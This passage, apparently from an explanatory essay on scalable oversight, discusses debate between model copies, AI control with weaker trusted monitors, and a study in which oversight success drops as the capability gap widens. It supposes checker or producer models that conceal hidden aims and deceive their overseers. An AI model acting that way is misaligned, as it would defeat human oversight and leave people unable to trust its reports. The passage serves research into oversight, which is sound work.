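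None of this shows whether the checker is honest. A checker that can follow everything the producer does may also be able to deceive people, who would then need the same evidence about its aims that they lack for the producer. In debate, the producer and critic are often copies of the same model, as they were in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Training rewards them for opposing each other, but if the model had a hidden aim, both copies might have it. Kenton and colleagues tried prompting the model to behave badly, and training still made it more accurate, more so with a critic than without one. But a prompt is a mild substitute for an aim that a model has acquired by itself and is trying to conceal.

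People can also use a weaker checker that they have better reason to trust. In a research field called AI control, a weaker model reviews the work of a stronger, untrusted one and passes the most suspicious parts to people. An older model may be too limited to carry out a complicated deception, and people have had longer to study it, but the same limits make it more likely to miss something.

How well a weaker model can check a stronger one therefore depends heavily on the gap in ability between them. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others, who tested weaker models as overseers of stronger ones in four games, including debate and a search for backdoors in code. In every game, the overseers succeeded less often as the gap grew. At a given gap, debate had the highest success rate.
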